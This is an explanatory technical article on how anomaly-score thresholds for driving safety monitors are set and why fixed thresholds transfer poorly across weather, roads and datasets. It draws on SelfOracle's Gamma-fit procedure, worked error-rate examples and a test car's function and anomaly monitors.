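# Anomaly thresholds in driving safety monitors: why fixed values transfer poorly and how adaptive calibration works

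## What a safety monitor does and where the threshold enters

An automated vehicle relies on neural networks to turn camera images, lidar returns (distances measured with laser pulses) and other signals into a description of the road, or directly into a steering angle. These networks make mistakes, often with high confidence. A safety monitor is a separate component that runs alongside the driving system and raises an alarm when the situation looks unsafe or unfamiliar. Many monitors summarize the situation as one number, the anomaly score, and raise an alarm when it passes a fixed value, the threshold.

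Safety monitors are older than machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit a person. Engineers can turn that rule into a check that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by laser. Both are in metres, and the point of danger follows from physics. Camera images don't allow a check like this, because no pixel value means "pedestrian ahead". Designers instead compute a score from statistical patterns in recorded driving. The score usually has no natural unit, so someone has to decide which value is too high.

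### One camera frame, from lens to alarm

SelfOracle is a monitor simple enough to follow step by step. Stocco and Calzana tested it in the Udacity simulator, where a neural network steers a car around a track using only camera images (*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2019).

1. The car's centre camera delivers a frame, roughly ten times a second.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code, produces a copy of the frame. Its training images came only from nominal data, meaning recordings of normal, failure-free driving. It therefore rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly.
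3. The monitor computes the reconstruction error *e*, the mean squared difference between the frame *x* and the copy *x′* over all *W* × *H* pixels and *C* colour channels: *e* = (1/*WHC*) Σ (*x* − *x′*)².
4. One odd frame should not stop a car, so the monitor averages the error over the last *k* frames. This average is the anomaly score.
5. The monitor compares the score with the threshold *θ* and raises an alarm if the score is at or above it.
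6. The alarm prompts a human to take over, or starts an automatic manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state.

Steps 1 to 4 are arithmetic on images. At step 5 the designer decides how much strangeness to tolerate, usually by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate for normal driving. Stocco and Calzana left step 6 for later work and checked the alarms against recorded drives. In one of their examples, the error stayed low in sunshine and rose moderately in light rain, as the car began to wander from the middle of the road. It crossed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road.

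### Four kinds of score

A monitor can take its data from the network's input, internal layers or output without changing the network (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*). The threshold depends more on what the score measures than on where the data come from. Four kinds of score are common.

SelfOracle's reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar the input is. If a car's training drives all took place in sunshine, an image of a snowy road at night would get a high score. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder monitor for runway detection in landing aircraft. It computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flags the image if any of the four lies in the extreme tails of the training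 values. All such scores are limited because unfamiliarity is not the same as danger. A network may cope well with its first snowfall and then fail on an ordinary sunny bend, and a score that depends only on the image doesn't take into account how the network interpreted it.

A monitor can also measure uncertainty from the outputs of the steering network. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained several copies of the same network from different random starting weights, fed them all the same frame, and used the variance of their outputs as the score. The copies steer almost alike on a familiar bend, but their steering angles vary widely on a snow-covered road at night. In the Udacity simulator, on a dataset with more than 250 failures, uncertainty scores caught 6 to 15% more failures than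 SelfOracle and a second monitor that used attention maps (images of which pixels influenced the steering). However, the vehicle has to hold every copy in memory and run it on every frame. Copies trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, in which case the variance stays low even though they are all wrong.

A monitor can also look for inconsistency between sensors or models that should agree. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) used two networks, trained with different methods, to separate moving objects from static ones in the same real-world lidar data. Their disagreements pointed to failures, most often in scenes that looked normal, where a monitor that scores unfamiliar input would have little to detect. A monitor can also check consistency over time, since a detected cyclist who vanishes and reappears from one video frame to the next is probably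 a detection error.

The fourth kind is a predicted safety margin, a time or distance to a collision. The best-known example is time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second it is 2 seconds; at 14 metres per second it falls to about 1.4. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, cite 1.5 seconds as a threshold from earlier literature, so the second case would set off an alarm and the first would not. (Here low values are the dangerous ones. Reversing the sign turns the margin into an anomaly score like the others.)

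A safety margin has a physical unit, but it depends on an assumption about how road users will move next. Time-to-collision uses only the current velocity and assumes that the car continues in a straight line, as *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out. On a bend, a parked car straight ahead can therefore trigger an alarm even though the road curves away from it. Other monitors, such as those in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024), instead forecast the safety metric from its recent history and warn if the forecast violates the limit.

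The assumptions behind a margin affect which errors the monitor makes. Yan and colleagues compared three margins on simulated traffic. The one that assumed worst-case behaviour from other vehicles had the highest recall, and the one that assumed other vehicles would hold their course while the monitored car took evasive action had the highest accuracy.

Schotschneider and colleagues conclude from their survey that no single monitor covers every risk. They advise combining several monitors, which also means setting several thresholds.

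### Two monitors in a test car

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have installed such a combination in a Volkswagen ID.3. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture with a Function Monitor, which checks for inconsistency, and an Anomaly Monitor, which checks for unfamiliar input.

The Function Monitor receives a list of detected objects from each of several perception networks. It first computes a Safe Zone around the car from speed, steering angle, braking distance and vehicle size, and drops every object outside it. Lidar and cameras differ in range and field of view, so without this filter, mismatches over distant cars would cause many needless alarms. The monitor then compares the class, distance and bounding-box size of the remaining objects between the lists. The thresholds for these differences come from a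 hazard analysis and risk assessment, the standard automotive procedure for identifying what can go wrong and how serious it would be. If a difference exceeds its threshold, the monitor raises a safety flag, and the system should exclude the network whose output differs from the majority.

The Anomaly Monitor applies autoencoders and related networks to the camera image. Its alarm should switch the car to a fallback that uses no machine learning. The fallback uses fixed geometric rules to group lidar points into clusters and fit rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording for later retraining, and a human operator in a remote control centre can step in. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes an earlier version that already had five driving modes, from fully autonomous driving to an emergency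 stop, but no anomaly monitor.

The team tested both monitors in a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld. For the Function Monitor, they stuck a poster of a car on a box and drove towards it. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network did not assign it to any vehicle class. With only two networks, a majority vote was not possible. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. For the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The training data contained no pedestrians in that posture, so the monitor flagged the scene and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception network on the recording, the same scene no longer triggered an alarm.

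Aslam and colleagues call this evaluation qualitative. They tested each monitor separately and have not yet validated the switch to the fallback. The test shows that the chain from sensor to emergency stop works in a real car. It produced no error rates, so it doesn't show how often the same thresholds would stop the car unnecessarily on a wet motorway, or fail to stop it for a real hazard.

### Counting the errors

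Evaluators test a monitor by cutting a recording into frames or short time windows, labeling each as safe or hazardous, and counting the alarms. In a hypothetical example, a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 has processed 1,000 windows, 50 of them hazardous.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous window (50)** | 40 | 10 |
| **Safe window (950)** | 95 | 855 |

The 95 alarms in safe windows are false alarms, and the 10 hazardous windows without an alarm are misses. Three rates follow:

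- Recall is the share of hazards that set off an alarm: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of safe windows that set off an alarm: 95 of 950, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 40 of 135, or about 30%.

An alarm counts towards recall only if it comes in time, and researchers have defined this differently. Stocco and Calzana required an alarm within a window of about three seconds that closed more than four seconds before the crash. Yan and colleagues used the recorded trajectories to calculate the last moment at which braking or steering could have prevented the collision, and required an alarm by then.

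Raising the threshold to 0.8 means that fewer windows reach it, both hazardous and safe. Perhaps 28 hazardous windows and 19 safe ones still set off an alarm, so the false alarm rate drops from 10% to 2%, but the share of missed hazards rises from 20% to 44%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 has the opposite effect, with fewer missed hazards and more false alarms. As long as the scores of safe and hazardous windows overlap, moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other.

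SelfOracle's results follow the same pattern. With its variational autoencoder (a type that learns a probability distribution over the codes) and the lower of two thresholds, recall in simulated bad weather and darkness was 77.0% and the false alarm rate was 11.9%. The higher threshold reduced the false alarm rate to 5.2% but also reduced recall to 55.9%. A miss can end in a crash, while a false alarm interrupts a system that was working, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts as a loss of availability.

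Precision also depends on how rare hazards are. If the invented monitor keeps its 80% recall and 10% false alarm rate but processes 100,000 windows with the same 50 hazards, it produces 40 correct alarms and 9,995 false ones, a precision of 0.4%. Precision measured on a test set full of staged failures can therefore be much higher than precision in ordinary driving, where hazards are rarer.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous window scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A score that ranks every hazardous window above every safe one has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring averages 0.5.

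A monitor can have a high AUROC, meaning it ranks anomalous driving above normal driving well, and still detect few anomalies because its threshold is too high. In the SelfOracle experiments, the variational autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.924, and a recurrent network that predicts each frame from the preceding ones reached 0.915. Stocco and Calzana set a threshold for each, aiming at 5% false alarms in normal driving. The autoencoder's recall was 77.0%, but the recurrent network's was only 9.8%. The recurrent network's threshold caused no false alarms at all in normal driving, so it was far higher than intended.

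### One number, many roads

Even a well-placed threshold suits only certain conditions, because road type, weather, light, speed, traffic and the current manoeuvre all change what normal scores look like. Together, these factors make up the context. Manufacturers limit the possible contexts by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the driving system should work. An ODD that covers both motorways and wet city streets still allows plenty of variation.

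A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to calibrate the monitor and the data it receives on the road. Some shifts, such as fog or camera noise, change how a scene looks but not what it contains. Others change the content, as in Ferreira and colleagues' example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer data and then used on people in winter clothes. A mismatch can also exist before deployment. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images for aircraft landing against their ODD's limits on position and attitude, and only about 64% of the images fell within them.

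Threshold transfer means taking a threshold from one context or dataset to another and keeping its error rates. SelfOracle's results show how easily this fails. At the lower of the two thresholds, the variational autoencoder had a false alarm rate of 4.6% in the sunny conditions it was trained on, close to the 5% target. With the same car and tracks but with rain, snow, fog or darkness added, the rate was 11.9%. At the higher threshold, it rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. Some of the extra alarms were arguably justified because the conditions were unusual, but no crash followed them and the evaluation counted them as errors.

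If one threshold works on every road, a manufacturer can set it once and defend it with one body of evidence. Otherwise, either the threshold has to change with the context, or the monitor needs a score whose normal range stays the same wherever the car goes.

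## How a fixed threshold is set

Engineers choose a fixed threshold before deployment, and the monitor applies the same value to every frame. They usually set it using recordings of normal driving, because recordings of failures are scarce. SelfOracle, the camera monitor described above, is a useful early case because its paper covers the whole procedure and includes a worked example.

### SelfOracle's procedure

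Stocco and colleagues drove ten laps on each of three simulated tracks in sunny weather and recorded 124,638 images. They trained the autoencoder on these nominal images and computed its reconstruction error on each of the same images. They then derived the threshold from the distribution of those errors in five steps.

1. Describe the errors with a Gamma distribution, a curve for quantities that are always positive and occasionally large. It has two parameters, the shape *α* and the rate *β*, and its density at error *e* is *f*(*e*) = *β*ᵅ *e*ᵅ⁻¹ exp(−*βe*) / Γ(*α*), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions.
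2. Choose *α* and *β* by maximum likelihood, meaning the pair of values under which the recorded errors would have been most probable. With *ē* as the mean error, the solution satisfies *β* = *α*/*ē* and ln *α* − ψ(*α*) = ln *ē* − (mean of ln *e*), where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The second equation has no closed solution, so a computer solves it numerically.
3. Choose an accepted false alarm rate *ε*, for example 1%.
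4. Set the threshold to *θ* = *F*⁻¹(1 − *ε*), where *F* is the cumulative distribution. A share 1 − *ε* of normal frames should then have an error below *θ*.
5. While the car drives, average the errors of the last *k* frames and compare the average with *θ*.

In the published example, the fit gives a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038, and the standard deviation is √15/392, about 0.010. An accepted false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065. At 5% it would be about 0.056, and at 0.01% about 0.086. (The paper calls *β* a rate but prints its solution as *ē*/*α*, which is the formula for the scale, the inverse of the rate. Anyone who codes the method from the paper and takes 392 as a scale gets a mean error of 5,880 and a monitor that never raises an alarm.)

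Stocco and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors because large errors are rare in normal driving. If the largest recorded error is 0.08, simple counting gives a false alarm rate of zero for every threshold above 0.08, which is too optimistic. The curve extends past the data, so it can still estimate a rate there. This matters at a rate of 0.01%, where only about 12 of 124,638 frames have errors above the threshold. At the 5% and 1% rates they actually tested, more than a thousand frames are above it, and counting would probably have worked as well. They found that lower rates made the monitor useless because recall fell almost to zero along with the false alarms.

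The fit doesn't help with step 3. In *DeepGuard*, Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) used the same Gamma rule in the same simulator and tried accepted false-alarm rates between 1% and 6%. They settled on 5% because the monitor detected almost nothing at 1%. They therefore chose *ε* based on how many failures the monitor caught, although in principle it expresses how many false alarms a driver will tolerate.

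### Five rules

Other monitors replace the Gamma curve with a different rule.

| Rule | Data it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted distribution | Nominal scores | The curve matches the upper tail of the scores |
| Mean plus *k* standard deviations | Nominal scores | Scores are roughly normal, if *k* is to imply a known false alarm rate |
| Empirical quantile | Many nominal scores, preferably from a calibration set | Enough scores lie beyond the threshold to locate it |
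| Best result on labeled data | Labeled safe and hazardous windows | Future hazards resemble the labeled ones |
| Hazard analysis | A physical model of the car and a judgement of tolerable harm | The score has a physical unit and the model holds |

The first four rules also assume that future normal scores will look like past ones. New weather breaks that assumption, as SelfOracle's false alarms in rain and fog showed. A threshold can also be wrong when road conditions stay the same.

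### When the curve does not fit

Stocco and colleagues justified the Gamma curve by assuming that the error at each pixel follows a normal distribution. Squared normal errors add up to something close to a Gamma distribution. If the thousands of pixel errors in an image were also independent and similar in size, the shape would be about half the number of pixel values, and normal frames would all have nearly the same error. The fitted shape was 15, which means that the standard deviation of the error across frames is about a quarter of its mean, presumably because some stretches of track are harder to rebuild than others. The Gamma curve is therefore a convenient approximation that is not guaranteed to be accurate in the tail, where the threshold lies.

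Step 5 creates a mismatch because the threshold comes from single frames but is compared with an average. If ten consecutive frames had independent errors, averaging would shrink the standard deviation from 0.010 to 0.003, and the average of normal frames would practically never reach 0.065. Real consecutive frames are nearly identical, so averaging has a smaller effect, but it still lowers the false alarm rate. Counting alarms per window of 30 frames raises the rate again, because one crossing anywhere in the window is enough, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel.

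In the sunny laps, the higher threshold was meant to give the variational autoencoder a false alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 0.2%. A convolutional autoencoder (one that processes images in small overlapping patches) had a rate of 2.2% at the threshold meant to give 5%, and raised no false alarms at the threshold meant to give 1%. At the 1% threshold, it also missed all 526 hazardous windows in bad weather, although its AUROC was 0.864. The weather and tracks in the sunny laps matched the training data, so distribution shift is unlikely to explain the misplaced thresholds.

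Setting the threshold at the mean plus *k* standard deviations is simpler but riskier. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses *k* = 5 for ship trajectories and states the assumption that errors are approximately normal. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses *k* = 3 to flag faults in sound data from inside electric cars. If scores are normal, 0.13% of them exceed the threshold at *k* = 3 and about one in 3.5 million at *k* = 5. Without that assumption, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 1/(1 + *k*²), which is 10% at *k* = 3 and 3.8% at *k* = 5.

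SelfOracle's example shows how much the choice of distribution matters. Suppose the errors follow a Gamma distribution with shape 15 and rate 392, but an engineer fits a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. For a 1% false alarm rate, the engineer would set the threshold at 0.061 instead of 0.065, and the true rate would be 2%. With a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, the true rate would be 0.56%, four times the rate implied by the normal distribution.

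The error can be much larger when nominal data mix two kinds of road. In a hypothetical recording, 90% of frames come from open motorway, with scores around 0.030, and 10% come from tunnels, with scores around 0.060. The standard deviation within each group is 0.003. The pooled mean is 0.033 and the pooled standard deviation is about 0.0095, so a normal fit with a 1% target gives a threshold of 0.055. About 95% of tunnel frames exceed it. The overall false alarm rate is 9.5%, and practically every alarm occurs in a tunnel, even though the calibration data included tunnels.

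A mixture of several normal curves can represent such data better. In *Improving Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Dynamic Threshold*, Aghaei Attar, Fabarisov and colleagues injected faults into sensor data from an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the wearer's body, and compared threshold rules. A single normal curve reached an F1 score (an average of precision and recall, defined below) of 67.8%, and a mixture reached 71.7%. The gain is modest, and a mixture must still model the tail correctly. Normal curves drastically underestimate how often harsh braking and aggressive acceleration occur, according to *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025).

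A few very large outliers in the recording inflate the standard deviation and raise the threshold. *CUSP* (2026), which describes a hazard monitor for off-road navigation, replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a score from the median). A few outliers hardly change either of these replacements.

### Counting instead of fitting

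An empirical quantile avoids the curve altogether. The engineer sorts the nominal scores and takes the value that a share *ε* of them exceed. For the hypothetical motorway and tunnels, the 99% quantile would be about 0.064, and the overall false alarm rate would be 1% as intended. (In tunnels it would still be 10%, since all the alarms would again fall there.)

Estimating a high quantile from ranked scores takes a lot of data. Of 1,000 independent scores, about ten should lie above the true 99% quantile, but by chance the number could easily be seven or thirteen. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so an hour of video gives much less information about the tail than the same number of independent frames would. Conformal prediction uses the same ranked scores with a small correction for sample size, and it guarantees a limit on the probability that a new score exceeds the threshold,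 provided the new score is exchangeable with the earlier ones.

The choice of recordings also affects the threshold. An autoencoder usually rebuilds its training images better than new ones, so a threshold taken from training errors tends to be too low. SelfOracle and *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025) both take their errors from the training set. The latter, an intrusion detector for vehicle networks, uses the 99th percentile of errors on harmless traffic. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robot manipulation, instead calibrates on successful runs held back from training. Its thresholds also vary with progress through the task, because scores rise and fall even in successful runs.

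Many engineers set the threshold so that 95% of normal data falls within it, often without saying why they chose that figure. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) uses the smallest threshold at which no more than 5% of lane-keeping vehicles' tracks cause a false alarm. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026), from outside driving safety, chooses the same figure because flagging 5% of its 22,605 bus trips produces about 57 alerts per service day, which an operator can review. The 5% is therefore based on how many alerts can be reviewed and doesn't estimate how many trips are abnormal.

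SelfOracle's windows last about three seconds, so an hour of driving contains about 1,200 of them. A false alarm rate of 5% per window therefore produces about 60 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 1% produces about 12. Lowering the rate also means missing more anomalies. In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026), one detector found 52.9% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate and 23.4% at 1%.

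Benchmarks use 95% in another sense that is easy to confuse with this one. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for finding unfamiliar objects in lidar data, reports FPR@95, which is the share of normal points that a monitor wrongly flags at the threshold where it detects 95% of the anomalous points. Setting that threshold requires labeled anomalies, which a designer with only normal recordings doesn't have.

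### Tuning on labeled failures

With labels for both safe and hazardous windows, an engineer can try many thresholds and keep the one that scores best on some metric. The chosen threshold depends on the metric. One option is F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Another is the geometric mean of recall and specificity, √(*R* × *S*), where specificity *S* is the share of safe windows without an alarm.

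These two measures can give conflicting results for the same monitor, as the earlier example with 50 hazardous and 950 safe windows shows at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Specificity | F1 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 30% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 60% | 98% | 0.58 | 0.74 |

F1 is higher at a threshold of 0.8, while the geometric mean is higher at 0.6. Precision falls when hazards become rarer, so the threshold chosen using F1 depends on the share of hazards in the test set. The geometric mean doesn't depend on that share, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a driver would hear for each real one. Neither measure accounts for the harm a crash causes. Grewal and colleagues used F3, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. In the example above, F3 is 0.68 at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.56 at 0.8.

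Their experiment also shows how a method that nominally needs no labels can end up relying on them. They fitted Gamma curves to the highest score in each window of normal driving and tried five accepted false alarm rates, from 5% down to 0.001%. They then reported each monitor at the rate with the best F3 on the recorded failures. The best rate was 5% for the monitor with attention maps, 1% for SelfOracle and 0.1% for the ensembles of steering networks. This is reasonable for comparing monitors at their best, but a manufacturer without recorded failures could not have known which rate to pick.

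When a test set is small, luck partly determines which threshold scores best. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated driving system in which a verifier rejects proposed manoeuvres that score too low. Of six thresholds tested on 34 routes, 0.43 did best, with 30 routes completed (88.2%), against 29 (85.3%) at 0.40 and 28 (82.4%) at 0.45. The paper doesn't claim that 0.43 is best elsewhere. Examples of real hazards are often even scarcer. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) hand-labelled 150 outputs of a driving model and found nine unsafe trajectories among the 100 in which the model's stated reasoning was sound. With only nine to detect, catching one more raises recall by 11 percentage points.

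A threshold can look easy to choose when the scores of normal data and of attacks on the vehicle barely overlap. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) plots both sets of scores together and picks a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. In that range the detector flagged 155 normal samples, or 3.98%, and missed no attack. But the gap between the two sets exists only for the attacks in the data, and a new attack may score inside it or among the normal samples.

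One compromise is to limit the false alarm rate first and then maximize recall. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated small-scale car in crossing traffic. They used 500 training scenarios to tune each signal's threshold for the highest recall that kept false alarms in harmless scenarios to 10% or less. They then froze the thresholds and tested them on 2,000 new scenarios. Using the same false alarm limit for every signal makes the comparison fair, since no monitor can look better merely by raising more alarms.

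However, the car's overall false alarm rate can exceed the budget set for each monitor. If fifteen independent monitors each had a 10% false alarm rate, at least one would raise an alarm in 79% of safe scenarios. Alarms from monitors that share the same distance measurements overlap heavily, so the real figure would be lower, but it has to be measured with all the monitors combined. Chahine and colleagues note that they had not tuned their two main signals to a joint budget.

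### Limits from a hazard analysis

Engineers following ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, start instead with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They assess how severe the harm from a malfunction could be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur, and whether the driver or others could still avoid it. They can then work backwards to the largest error the car can tolerate.

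A fixed threshold can be derived from a car's stopping distance, without any anomaly data. A hypothetical car at 50 km/h takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It travels 7 metres before braking and 16 metres while braking, 23 in total. If it starts to react 25 metres from an obstacle, it stops with 2 metres to spare, so overestimating the distance by more than 2 metres could cause a collision. Two metres is therefore a defensible limit for the disagreement between camera and lidar, but only if the braking model is accurate. On a wet road where the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle even if the sensors measured the distance correctly.

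Aslam and colleagues take this approach in the Function Monitor of their test car. They don't publish the numeric limits, so outsiders can't check how strict the limits are or how much they depend on speed.

Some physical scores have a natural limit. Chahine and colleagues divide the deceleration needed to avoid a collision by the most the brakes can deliver. When this ratio exceeds 1, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. They use the last moment before the ratio exceeds 1 to judge whether an alarm came in time.

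Reconstruction error offers no such starting point, because no law connects an error of 0.065 to a stopping distance. Hussain and colleagues cite ISO 26262 for the design of their car's responses, but they took the limits from simulated drives. An error of 0.05 triggers mild measures such as a lane departure warning, 0.059 triggers a reduction in speed, and 0.069, above which most crashes occurred, triggers emergency braking. For scores like this one, engineers can use a hazard analysis to determine how many misses are tolerable, but they still need data to find the threshold that keeps misses within that limit.

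### Recent monitors and the unit of the false alarm rate

All of these rules except the Gamma fit appear in monitors published in 2025 and 2026, with quantiles and false alarm budgets the most common. SelfOracle is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), but researchers who reuse its autoencoders don't always keep its threshold rule. *MarMot* (2023), for example, sets the autoencoders' thresholds from seven reference recordings and adds a 10% margin to avoid false alarms.

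Researchers have changed how they express the false alarm budget. A rate per frame, per window and per hour are different quantities, and a threshold set for one can miss the target for another. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports this problem for a model that predicts when drivers will take over from the automation. With a target of 5% per short time interval, the model had a false alarm rate of 5.3% per interval on new data. But each window contains several intervals, and 10.0% of windows had a false alarm. When the threshold was set from the highest score in each window, with a target of 2% of windows, 2.3% had a false alarm, but the model detected only 102 of 308 takeovers.

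A false-alarm rate per hour is closer to what a driver experiences. *CUSP* keeps a running total of unusually high scores. It uses a short warm-up drive at each site to find the lowest alarm level that the total crosses no more than a chosen number of times per hour. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark of real drives for predicting handovers between driver and automation, compares models at fixed numbers of false alarms per driving hour. At one false alarm per hour, two of its models caught 28% of events in one task and about 2% or fewer in another.

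Limiting false alarms to a low rate, such as one per hour, requires far more normal driving data than setting a threshold at a 5% quantile. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives, to set thresholds for a monitor that estimates whether a planned path will lead to a collision. At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected between 33.6% and 54.0% of collision episodes, depending on the planning system. The validation data contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to test a rate of one false alarm per hour. At that rate, ten hours of driving would contain about ten false alarms, barely enough to set a threshold for a single set of driving conditions.

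## Why the same threshold behaves differently on another road

A threshold can fail on a new road for four reasons. Normal scores may be higher or lower there than in the calibration data. The calibration data may mix several contexts, so that the threshold fits their average but none of them individually. The same score may mean safe driving in one place and danger in another. Hazards may be more frequent or mistakes may have worse consequences, in which case even a score that behaves the same on both roads needs a different threshold. A rainy night can involve all four, and they don't all require moving the threshold in the same direction.

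### Normal scores shift

The Gamma curve from SelfOracle's worked example (shape 15, rate 392) shows how much the false alarm rate can change with the road. Suppose the car moves to a road with more foliage, which is harmless but multiplies every reconstruction error by a factor *c*. A frame now exceeds the threshold *θ* if its error on the original road would have exceeded *θ*/*c*, so the false alarm rate becomes 1 − *F*(*θ*/*c*). The table gives the new rate for thresholds set at three accepted false alarm rates.

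| Change in scores | Set for 5% | Set for 1% | Set for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 0.4% | 0.03% | under 0.0001% |
| None | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% higher | 11% | 2.9% | 0.06% |
| 20% higher | 19% | 6.6% | 0.25% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 28% | 3.8% |

If every error on the new road is 20% larger, the false alarm rate rises by a factor of about 4 at the loosest setting and 25 at the strictest. Thresholds far out in the tail keep false alarms rare, but a shift in the errors multiplies their false alarm rate the most. If the new road instead adds a constant equal to 20% of the mean error, the 1% false alarm rate becomes 4.0%.

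A drop in scores is harder to notice than a rise. The monitor raises fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement, but if the scores of hazardous frames have also fallen, it misses more of them.

SelfOracle's experiments contain shifts in both directions. Stocco and Calzana ran 72 simulations, one for each combination of three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions. One condition was sunny, like the training data. The other seven were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather. Their intensity rose and fell over 60 seconds.

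| Monitor | Set for | False alarms, sunny | False alarms, new conditions | Recall, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77.0% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 55.9% |
| Deep autoencoder | 5% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 55.9% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 5% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.6% |

The variational autoencoder's false alarm rate rose by a factor of 2.6 at the looser setting and about 25 at the stricter one, as in the Gamma example. The convolutional autoencoder's false alarm rate fell to a quarter of its value in sunny conditions. Fog and darkness may have removed fine detail that this network reconstructed poorly, although the experiment didn't test that explanation. An engineer who raised the threshold because they expected bad weather to raise scores would have made this monitor even less sensitive.

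The 11.9% probably understates how often the score was too high. Stocco and Calzana assumed that one alarm starts a recovery manoeuvre, so they dropped further false alarms that directly followed it. Their published counts allow a rough correction. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at its stricter setting, so none were dropped, and its count of 16,242 safe windows is complete. The variational autoencoder, set for 5%, correctly classified only 7,622 windows as safe. If the rest were all alarms, its score crossed the threshold in about 53% of safe windows, and in 31% at the stricter setting. This monitor apparently kept raising alarms for long stretches in new weather.

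Stocco and Calzana reply that they expected more alarms, because the altered tracks differ substantially from the training tracks even where the car drives safely. Whether such alarms are errors depends on the monitor's purpose. A safety case covers only the ODD, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats OOD detection as a way to recognise when a vehicle has left the ODD. By that standard, an alarm in the first shower is correct if the ODD excludes rain, even if the car would have driven safely, and an error if the ODD includes rain. SelfOracle's stated aim is instead to predict crashes and departures from the road, which makes the extra alarms errors. An alarm that stays on throughout a shower also gives no extra warning in the seconds before a crash.

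Sometimes a change in conditions does more damage than a new threshold can repair. In *ATTA*, Gao, Yan and He (2023) tested detectors that score every pixel of a street photograph for anomalies, to find strange objects on the road. They used 30 photographs with pasted-in objects, then added smog, colour changes and blur to the same images. For PEBAL, the best of the detectors, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.676 as the scores of ordinary and strange pixels became mixed together. Its false alarm rate at 95% recall rose from 1.5% to 97%. Since that measure allows a new threshold for each set of images, no other threshold would have kept the recall with fewer false alarms.

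The same effect occurs in factory inspection. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) reports tests in which the camera image was darker or zoomed out. At the strongest settings, two detectors gave most defect-free products a higher anomaly score than the median defective product received in an undisturbed image.

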